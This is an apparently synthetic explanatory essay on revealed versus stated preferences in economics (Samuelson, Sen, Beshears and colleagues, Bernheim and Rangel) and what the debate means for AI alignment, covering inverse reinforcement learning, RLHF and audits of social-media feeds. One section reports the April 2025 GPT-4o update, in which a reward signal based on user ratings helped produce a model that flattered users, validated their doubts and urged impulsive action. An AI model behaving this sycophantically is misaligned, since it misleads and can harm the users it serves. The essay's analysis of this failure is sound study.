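# Revealed and Stated Preferences: What the Economists' Debate Means for AI Alignment

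## What is revealed preference, and why did Sen object to it?

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. A stated preference is a ranking that the person reports in words, for example in a survey or a written instruction. Economists have argued since 1938 over whether choices show what someone wants, and whether what the person says should also count. The same question now arises in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what humans want, because researchers have to decide what evidence of human wishes a system should learn from. Economists came to the question from a narrower problem, the theory of consumer demand.

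### Samuelson's problem

Early utility theory treated satisfaction as a quantity. Blume and Easley recount in *Rationality* (2007) that Jeremy Bentham saw utility as a physical measure of pain and pleasure that one could in principle calculate. By the 1930s economists had largely given up this idea. They had found that they could derive demand from indifference curves, each of which joins the bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally well. Drawing these curves required only a ranking of bundles, not a measure of the pleasure each one gave.

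Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought this clean-up was incomplete. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he pointed out that introspection gives no better access to indifference curves than to utility. The curves' shape depended on the assumption that the more tea a consumer has, the less coffee she will give up for another cup of tea. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it led to plausible demand functions. If there was no other reason, using the curves to explain demand was circular.

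Samuelson's solution was to start with purchases. An economist can observe prices, incomes and what people buy, and Samuelson showed that requiring those purchases to be consistent with one another yields much of what his colleagues had derived from utility. He wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase Blume and Easley quote. The name "revealed preference" came later, and Samuelson used it in the title of his 1948 article, *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*.

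It is unclear how literally Samuelson meant all this. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews everything Samuelson wrote on utility as a student and concludes that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without assigning them quantities of utility. If so, the strict doctrine that economists should deal only with choices probably came more from Samuelson's readers than from him.

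### The weak axiom

The consistency requirement, called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys one bundle when they could afford another never buys the second when they could afford the first. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x at prices p when a different bundle y would have cost no more. Then p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x (each quantity times its price, added up). If the shopper buys y at some other prices q, then x must cost more than y at those prices, so q·x > q·y.

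A shopper can buy two goods, priced at 1 and 2. She buys the bundle x = (4, 3), four units of the first good and three of the second, for 4 + 6 = 10. The bundle y = (6, 2) also costs 10, so she could have bought y instead. If she later buys y, whether her two choices are consistent depends on the prices she faces then.

| Prices when she buys y | Cost of x | Cost of y | Weak axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
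| (1, 3) | 4 + 9 = 13 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Holds: x costs more than she spends |
| (2, 1) | 8 + 3 = 11 | 12 + 2 = 14 | Fails: she could have had x and kept 3 |

At prices (1, 3), the second good has become more expensive and she has shifted away from it, as one would expect. At (2, 1), she pays 14 for the bundle she turned down before, although her earlier choice would have cost only 11. No fixed ranking in which more is better could explain both purchases.

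The weak axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies among three or more. Suppose someone has $2 a day to spend on one hot drink. When tea is $2, coffee $1 and cocoa $3, she buys tea. When tea is $3, coffee $2 and cocoa $1, she buys coffee. When tea is $1, coffee $3 and cocoa $2, she buys cocoa. No two of these days break the weak axiom, because she can afford each pair of drinks on only one day. Yet she has chosen tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, and no consistent ranking can produce all three choices.

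Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a strong axiom that rules out such circles of any length. The philosopher of economics Lukas Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) that if a person's purchases satisfy this axiom, some utility function yields the same demand. Samuelson had seen little importance in the missing piece in 1938, but in 1950 he declared that he had always been after a theory with the full empirical content of ordinal utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a utility function from a finite list of choices, so a programme that set out to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for computing it.

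Economists now use those tools to predict people's choices, by fitting a utility function to the choices they have already observed. But as Blume and Easley point out, an observer who knows only that someone has chosen consistently in one set of situations can't infer anything about what they will choose in a new one. The prediction also depends on something stable in the person that produces the choices.

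### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticized this unspoken assumption, that choices reveal a preference that already exists, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In a line that Silva-Leander quotes in *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011), Sen said the rationale of the whole approach lay in "this assumption of revelation", despite what Samuelson had said about dropping utility. Economists rely on the assumption when they call a market outcome efficient, because they treat each shopper's purchases as a sign of what makes that shopper better off. If purchases aren't a sign of that, prices carry no information about welfare.

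Sen used the prisoners' dilemma to show how inferring preferences from choices can fail. Suppose police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each will serve two years if both stay silent and ten if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twenty. Each cares only about his own sentence, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does. But both follow a norm against informing on a partner, so both stay silent. An observer who infers preferences from choices, and who knows that each trusts the other to stay silent, will wrongly conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free while the other serves twenty. People who follow such a norm, in Sen's words, "behave as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own. Observing more of their choices would not reveal the mistake, because they may stay silent a hundred times in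 a row and satisfy every axiom of revealed preference.

Sometimes the prisoners do care about each other, and then the observer has read them correctly. But Sen's later work, which Osmani sets out in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment, two motives that can produce identical behaviour. In sympathy, another person's suffering lowers one's own welfare, so helping them also serves oneself. In commitment, one acts on a principle or for someone else's sake, even at a cost to oneself.

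Another answer is to widen "preference" to include any motive a person acts on, such as duty or religion. The prisoners then prefer silence by definition. Silva-Leander, following the economist John Harsanyi, objects that the word would then mean only "behaviour" and couldn't support any conclusion about what is good for the person. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a choice shows when people have more than one kind of motive.

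Silva-Leander addresses this with a model in which each person has two rankings, one by personal utility and one by reasoned principle. He assumes that anyone who picks x over y must rank x higher on at least one of them, and that an outsider with no further information should think the two rankings equally likely to favour x. The probabilities that each ranking favours x must then add up to at least one, and because they are equal, each is at least one half. This conclusion is far weaker than the one economists usually draw from a choice, but it still provides some information. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the probabilities are equal, which would be a poor guess about two prisoners from a gang with a code of silence.

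The observer misreads the prisoners even though their choices are consistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, turned to people whose choices only appear inconsistent. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a guest leaves the last apple on the table so as not to seem greedy, but would take one if there were several. She chooses no apple over an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, which violates the weak axiom, as Osmani notes, even though both times she wants an apple and wants to be polite.

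The quickest way to clear up the guest's case would be to ask her, and Sen's 1973 paper defended asking. He thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them, and discarded a main source of knowledge by ignoring what people say. Blume and Easley collect several of economists' reasons for distrusting what people say. Fritz Machlup warned in 1946 that people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable or at least incomplete, and that survey respondents may have goals that do not include telling the truth. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people may have no access to the mental states that guided their decisions. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the strictest position, arguing in 2005 that once economists have identified a theory's testable implications, "the non-choice evidence that motivated a novel theory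 becomes irrelevant."

These are good reasons to check what people say against what they do, but they don't come close to justifying ignoring what people say, because actions can mislead in the same way. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* develops Sen's point, arguing that whether someone's behaviour expresses an inner ranking or serves a covert strategy is an open empirical question, and that a person may want to hide what he wants.

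### Recent defenders and a reply

Most philosophers of economics came to reject the view that preferences are nothing more than choices. Johanna Thoma, Christopher Clarke and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended it, and Beck's article in the philosophy journal *Ergo* is a reply to them. They defend it only as an account of what "preference" means in economics, where saying that someone prefers tea to coffee just means that she would choose tea over coffee in certain circumstances. Clarke stresses that "preference" here is a technical term. An economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning her state of mind, and still use the technical sense at work.

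This partly answers the objection from the prisoners' case. If "prefers" just means "would choose", the silent prisoners do prefer silence, and the economist has made no mistake. But she has also said nothing about what they want, so she can no longer infer their welfare from their choices, which was the inference Sen attacked.

Defenders of revealed preference still have to account for beliefs. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. A forecast that he will keep choosing wasabi will probably fail, so anyone who infers preferences from choices must know what the chooser believed. Thoma accepts this and proposes describing the options as the chooser sees them, including every perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Sen's guest is then offered "the last apple" on one occasion and "one apple of several" on the other, so her choices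 are no longer inconsistent.

Beck replies that this recipe brings back the motives Thoma wanted to leave out. The obvious reason a feature changes someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an economist who looks for the features that matter is in effect looking for the person's motives. The reply is strong but perhaps not decisive, because an economist could in principle find the relevant features by removing them one at a time and watching what the person does, with no theory of why they matter. That would take a great many trials, and the economist would still have to know what the person believed in each.

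Defenders of revealed preference have more trouble explaining how preferences cause choices. People say that a diner chose the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If that preference is only a pattern in her choices, the explanation seems to be that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh responds with an account of causation on which X causes Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. One choice can cause another in this sense, as when turning on the gas leads someone to strike a light. Beck answers with the example of a woman who picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If someone altered only the first act, so that her hand landed on the tea but nothing else about her changed, she would presumably still pick the coin toss for coffee. Changing both choices would require changing whatever in her produces them, and that looks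 like a preference in the ordinary sense.

Vredenburgh also suggests reading claims about preferences as claims that a person chooses x in a certain kind of context. Beck grants that some theories of social norms can be restated this way, because they hold that people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it. But an expectation is a mental state, so the context still includes psychology. The prisoners' dilemma is harder to restate. Economists explain why two self-interested prisoners confess by citing how they rank the four possible outcomes. But each prisoner can only choose whether to confess or stay silent, so the ranking is hard to read as a report of what they choose.

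Thoma also argues that the alternatives are no better. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. A consistent ranking of her options has to include items like "tea on a day with an important meeting", and hardly anyone consciously forms such detailed attitudes. Thoma concludes that preferences, as economists use the term, cannot be mental states. Beck replies that preferences need not be conscious to be mental states. A preference could be whatever mechanism in the person generates the whole pattern of choices, just as other mental states may be whatever plays a certain causal role. He also uses the example against Thoma. An observer who sees the woman only on days without an important meeting will always rank coffee above tea. That ranking accurately summarizes the observed choices, but it will wrongly predict coffee on the morning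 of a meeting. Beck's argument is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to predict choices in new situations.

### Machines that infer aims

Computer scientists have built methods that make the same kind of inference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, starts instead from an agent's observed behaviour and computes a reward function that would explain it, assuming that the agent acts well according to that function. Many functions will fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all actions equally good and so is compatible with any behaviour, so Ng and Russell had to add further criteria for picking one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model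 on people's judgements about which of its outputs is better. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as scores, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. Whether such a verdict is a choice or a statement is disputed. Sen's prisoners would be a hard case for inverse reinforcement learning, because a program given only the prison sentences and the prisoners' steady silence could explain the silence by a reward for sparing the partner, and nothing in their behaviour would show that this explanation was wrong.

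## When do people's choices misrepresent their interests?

Sen's prisoners act against their own interests on principle, but people also do so by mistake. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) ask when an observer should suspect such a mistake. They contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They treat what people say as one more kind of evidence about normative preferences.

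People's choices often match their interests. When a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, she prefers chocolate. But when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, her choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as her tastes. In surveys, workers rate their employer's shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

### Five warning signs

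People often end up with an option only because someone else made it the default. Beshears and colleagues cite records from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to opt in, 25 to 43% had enrolled six months after joining, even though three of the four companies offered generous matching contributions. When the companies enrolled everyone and let them opt out, 86 to 96% were in the plan after six months, an increase of 50 to 67 percentage points. Workers had the same options under both rules, so an observer who inferred their preferences from enrolment would conclude under one rule that most of them did not want to save, and under the other that nearly all did. Defaults have this effect partly because people put off filling in the form, and partly because they take the default for advice. The figures don't show which enrolment rate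 is closer to what workers want, but for at least half the workers, being in or out of the plan is very weak evidence of what they want.

Complexity has a similar effect, because people postpone hard problems and avoid options they don't understand. Participation in a plan is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on its menu. When two firms offered workers a single ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, even though workers kept all their other options. Decisions about the distant future are also complex because they depend on forecasts. Someone who cares little about old age and expects high medical bills may save as little as someone who cares a great deal but underestimates the bills.

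Limited experience is the third warning sign. Credit card holders learn to pay on time by paying late fees, but people usually retire only once, so they can't learn from a previous attempt. They also seem to learn little from other people's losses. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees lost retirement savings held in company shares, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers.

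Beshears and colleagues are more cautious about whether marketing leads people to choose against their interests. If someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind test enjoys Coke more from a Coke bottle, buying Coke may not be a mistake. Investing in an expensive fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index is harder to defend. S&P 500 funds all offer essentially the same product, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and differences in service don't explain the range.

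For choices over time, the paper gives a formal model of present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. A person multiplies whatever happens now by 1, whatever happens one period from now by βδ, two periods from now by βδ², and so on. Here δ is ordinary discounting per period, and β, when it is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate. Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and an investment costs 4 units of utility and pays back 6 one period later. When she considers it well in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she halves both:

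−(1/2)(4) + (1/2)(6) = +1

She plans to invest. When the moment comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, but she still halves the benefit:

−4 + (1/2)(6) = −1

Now she never invests unless she can commit herself in advance, in which case she always does. Both are choices, so revealed preference supports both verdicts, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that an economist needs a further normative assumption to pick one. Siding with the plan because 6 is more than 4 assumes that her welfare counts equally at all times. People's actual savings don't fit that assumption, since they imply a discount rate of about 5% a year. The only reason for discounting that Beshears and colleagues find easy to defend is the risk of dying, which is about 0.2% a year for a forty-year-old American.

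### Six remedies

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate normative preferences and recommend using them together, because none is good enough alone. The most ambitious is structural estimation. An economist writes down a model of behaviour that includes the suspected biases, fits it to data, and decides which fitted parameters reflect the person's normative preferences. She might estimate a worker's risk aversion and his present bias, β, then keep the first and set β to 1, which means no present bias. This makes her assumptions explicit, but it takes a lot of work, and the answer may be wrong if the model is. She also can't determine from the data which parameters to discard.

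Some remedies change how people choose, or whose choices count. An employer can remove the default and require every new worker to say yes or no by a deadline. At one firm that tried this, about 95% complied within 30 days, some after repeated reminders, and enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. The firm still needed a hidden default for the other 5%, and requiring a choice doesn't correct errors that have other causes. An economist can also give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month, so beginners' late fees are poor evidence of what they want. But this remedy requires a situation that stays much the same while people learn, which retirement saving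 lacks.

Averaging over many people helps if their errors roughly cancel out, but it hides real differences between them. It also fails when most people err in the same direction, as they probably do with their employer's shares. Another approach is to trust experts and people with training, provided they have no conflict of interest. Brief instruction doesn't replace years of education. Researchers used a two-page survey to teach workers about their employer's matching contribution, but those who weren't in the plan still didn't join. These workers were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty, so they were turning down a free gain.

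### Asking people

The remaining remedy is to ask people what they want. Economists have traditionally dismissed the answers because, unlike choices, they usually have no real consequences for the person who gives them. People's poor record of carrying out their plans seems to support this view. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did.

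Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take such answers at face value, but like Sen they object to ignoring them. The employees' answers were bad forecasts but can still be evidence of what the employees wanted. The model predicts that someone who has the present bias in the example above, and doesn't know it, will sincerely say she is going to invest and then fail to do it. An economist who throws out her statement is left with only the −1. Smokers' statements about quitting were not all idle talk either, since 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had tried and failed in the past year, stopping for at least a day.

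The other arguments for self-reports are more practical. Interviewers can collect them when there is no choice to observe, for example by asking a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat. People can also report how confident they are in a choice. Investors who pick low-fee index funds are more confident in their choice than those who pick high-fee ones, so Beshears and colleagues suggest trusting choices more when people are confident in them. But confidence can't be the whole test, since a worker who wrongly thinks her employer's shares are safe may feel sure about it.

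Economists often infer how much people value a longer life from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways too, and that the people who take them are not typical. The method also requires workers to weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Asking people what they value also has problems, since they may say that relationships matter more than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable by default.

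Abdel Haq and colleagues asked Americans to choose between pairs of complete life stories with randomly varied incomes and ages at death, so that nobody had to think about probabilities. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. Averaging thousands of answers removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that most people share. The researchers also gave the pairs to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, whose choices predicted a respondent's choice better than another respondent's choice did. The researchers can't yet say whether such models pick up people's preferences or only their biases.

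### From savings plans to news feeds

Designers of recommendation systems mostly rely on behaviour, because clicks are plentiful and survey answers are scarce. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues applied the 2008 argument to these designers. They cite Beshears and colleagues, adopt the term "normative preferences", and argue that designers wrongly assume that users' behaviour shows what users rationally prefer and what will make them better off. Their savings example is the default effect in a new setting. If workers save more when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of current pay, an algorithm will infer that people like to save or that they don't, depending on which group it was trained on. They find something like present bias on Netflix, where users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow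 ones the algorithm recommends.

Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining evidence from people's behaviour with their statements, and running experiments. They wouldn't rely on statements alone, because people often know what they prefer without knowing why. In one experiment, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and afterwards used Facebook 22% less than before, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

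If behaviour misleads in this way, a feed that maximizes engagement should include posts that users, when asked, would rather not see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed so, judged by their behaviour, they prefer it.

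In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Engagement therefore ran against users' stated preferences on political tweets, but across the whole feed it was a weak guide to them. The audit doesn't show whether either matched users' interests, and the stated preferences had a partisan slant. When the researchers re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each user said they wanted, hostility fell, but almost entirely because less of it was aimed at the user's own side. The re-ranking had few tweets to draw on, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

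A newer audit suggests that some kinds of behaviour mislead much more than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. Likes and reposts also fitted people's stated values, but replies fitted them only slightly for Republicans and not at all for Democrats, presumably because people often reply in order to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues observed fairly few replies and haven't tested the mechanism causally, but if they are right, X could match feeds to users'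 values much better while still learning only from behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses during training with several reward signals, and that for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

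Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In the terms of Beshears and colleagues, it trusted an average over many people whose errors ran in the same direction, and it overruled informed judges. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is roughly the remedy one would expect for present bias.

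The case supports Morewedge and colleagues less clearly than it first appears to, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not isolated the effect of the ratings. A thumbs-up is also more like a stated preference than a click is, since the user is deliberately giving an opinion. If people's explicit opinions can push a model towards flattery, asking people what they want instead of observing what they do is not enough. It also matters when they answer, and whether they have had time to see the results of the advice.

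### Is there a true preference to find?

All of this assumes that people have interests that their choices sometimes fail to express. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that economists can make sense of this idea. They mainly criticize Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman. These writers want to recover the preferences a person would act on with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent.

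In one thought experiment, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. He is then given Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, while his feelings stay the same. He now knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. That knowledge may not settle which is better for him overall, and if it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye. Real experiments raise the same difficulty. Students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. These valuations are hard to reconcile, but the inconsistency doesn't show that either one is a mistake.

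The objection applies to Beshears and colleagues too, especially to structural estimation. Setting β to 1 treats the person who made the plan as the real one and the person who dropped it as malfunctioning. But the objection doesn't undermine a good part of their evidence. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they buy the same energy at a higher price, because those options have an objective ranking. Buying overpriced index funds and incurring late fees look like mistakes of the same kind. Infante and colleagues also don't object when economists tidy up inconsistent data so that a model can use it, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted.

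Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, denies that purified preferences require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. We can infer from her other attitudes that she would skip the binges if she were rational, without any theory of a hidden reasoner. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answer that he still relies on such a theory without admitting it. The best version of Hausman's reply avoids this by leaving mental processes out of the definition. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another and otherwise as close as possible to what they are now. We can judge her attitudes by this standard even if nothing inside her already meets it.

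This definition seems to me enough for the woman with the sugar binges, but not for the mug. A student could become consistent by raising one valuation or lowering the other, and the definition doesn't specify which. For such cases, Beshears and colleagues want governments to advise people only when different measures of their interests mostly agree, to leave them free to ignore the advice, and not to intervene when the measures conflict. The designer of a feed can't avoid intervening, because some post has to come first, just as something has to go at the front of the cafeteria counter.

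## Can conflicting choices guide an AI without a theory of true preferences?

Economists and computer scientists have separately proved that when people's choices conflict, no amount of data on what they choose is enough to identify their true preferences. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed giving up the search for a true preference and relying on the parts of people's choices that don't conflict.

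### Why more data doesn't help

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, start with the easiest case, a perfectly rational person whom an observer can watch making any number of choices. They allow her happiness to depend on the menu as well as on what she chooses from it. A dieter, for instance, may enjoy an apple less when candy is on the table. Each choice then reveals which option on a menu makes her happiest, but not whether she would have been happier with a different menu. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that any record of choices is consistent with any menu being the best one for her. In their extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful early death, yet would be happiest if death were her only option. Letting her choose between menus wouldn't reveal this, because that choice would itself give her a way to avoid death, and she would be happiest without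 one.

Common sense rules out that story, but it doesn't settle more ordinary ones. Someone who gives money away whenever she has the chance may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and wish nobody had asked. An AI assistant sorting her mail couldn't tell from her donations whether to pass charity appeals on or filter them out. If it asked, she would become responsible for the refusal, which may be what she wanted to avoid. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the menu of options doesn't itself affect happiness, but no choice can confirm that assumption.

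With assumptions of this kind, choices can reveal a good deal, including people's mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman betting on a coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she favors the bet that pays more on heads, and with no earlier flips she takes the bet that pays more on average. If she values money the same however the coin lands, she must believe that after a streak the other side is more likely. Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who knows about her mistake can see that she expects tails and infer that she likes oranges better than apples, while one who insisted that she was rational might conclude that she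 sometimes likes less fruit.

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a program that has to infer someone's reward function without information about how rational the person is. They model the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The program's only data is the behaviour, p(R). Even with data on what the person would do in every situation, it can't recover R, because for any reward function some planner produces the same behaviour. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and reliably choose what he likes less. In general, if the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as if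 its sign were reversed.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the right one. Some absurd pairs are probably simpler still, such as a zero reward for everything combined with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that this makes a realistic pair more complex, but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition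 of "realistic". They conclude that a program that infers preferences needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Samuelson's 1948 article and psychologists' work on biases, but not Kőszegi and Rabin or Bernheim and Rangel, so they seem to have reached their result independently. The two results also differ. An alignment researcher who assumed that people are rational to escape Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would still face Kőszegi and Rabin's.

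### Welfare without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid both problems by defining welfare in terms of choice. Someone who always picks tea is then better off with tea by definition, and the reversed reading does not arise. The drawback is that the woman who gives only out of guilt also counts as better off giving. On their view, a choice can deserve respect simply because the person made it, whatever it shows about her mind. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that one might also defer to choices because they are a good proxy for well-being, or because a general policy of deference leads to better government.

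Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature such as timing, wording or which option is the default, that may change the choice but doesn't count as part of the options. An evaluator then picks a welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations in which she will take the person's choices as guidance. Within that domain, the unambiguous choice relation P* ranks x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

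Someone has to decide which features belong to the options and which belong to the ancillary conditions, d. Thoma advises describing the options by every feature that changes the choice. Following this advice fully would remove all the conflicts, but each option would then be available in only one situation, so no choice could guide any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. If a planner picks a car for someone, its colour means the same as before, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person would have chosen doesn't carry over, so it is an ancillary condition.

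Suppose an AI assistant's user can spend half an hour at nine in the evening on a language lesson, a feed of short videos or a feed full of adverts. She sometimes chooses among them in the morning and sometimes at nine.

| Options for the evening | Choice in the morning | Choice at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson, video feed | Lesson | Video feed |
| Lesson, advert feed | Lesson | Lesson |
| Video feed, advert feed | Video feed | Video feed |
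| All three | Lesson | Video feed |

Her choices conflict because they concern the same half-hour, so they can't be explained by her liking lessons at breakfast and videos at night. With all eight choices in the domain, P* ranks the lesson and the video feed above the advert feed but does not rank those two against each other. The assistant should therefore never open the advert feed when it could open either of the others, but P* does not determine which of those to open.

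P* can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranks x above y, y above z, and z above x, and a person has to choose among all three. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something in every situation, and that every finite menu appears somewhere in the domain. Without the second assumption, cycles are possible. The shopper who chose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea never had all three to choose from. If she did and took tea, P* would no longer rank cocoa above tea, because she would have chosen tea with cocoa available.

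P* also never contradicts a choice within the domain. If the user picks y from a menu, P* cannot rank anything else on that menu above y, because x P* y means that she never picks y when x is available. P* includes every ranking in any other relation that never contradicts her choices. If such a relation ranks x above y, she never chose y when x was available, so P* ranks x above y too. A designer who wants to rank the lesson against the video feed must therefore contradict some of the user's choices or leave some out of the domain.

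How much P* leaves unranked depends on how badly the choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when people's inconsistencies are small, P* is close to ordinary revealed preference. For someone with present bias who decides day by day, they expect P* to be informative about short-term procrastination but perhaps not about retirement. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that P* can be incomplete because its requirement is so strong.

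### Which choices to leave out

Dropping the nine o'clock choices would produce a full ranking, with the lesson first, then the video feed, then the adverts. But the designer needs a reason to drop them. Some people would say that the user judges best in the morning, away from temptation, and others that she overthinks things then and can only appreciate a reward when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices alone can't settle this dispute.

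The reason they find most convincing is evidence that the person misperceived her options, because she overlooked some of them, forgot relevant facts or predicted the consequences wrongly. They call such situations suspect, and define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Such a visitor wrongly thinks that crossing an empty road is one of his options. The evaluator can set this choice aside and follow the choices he makes when paying attention to the traffic.

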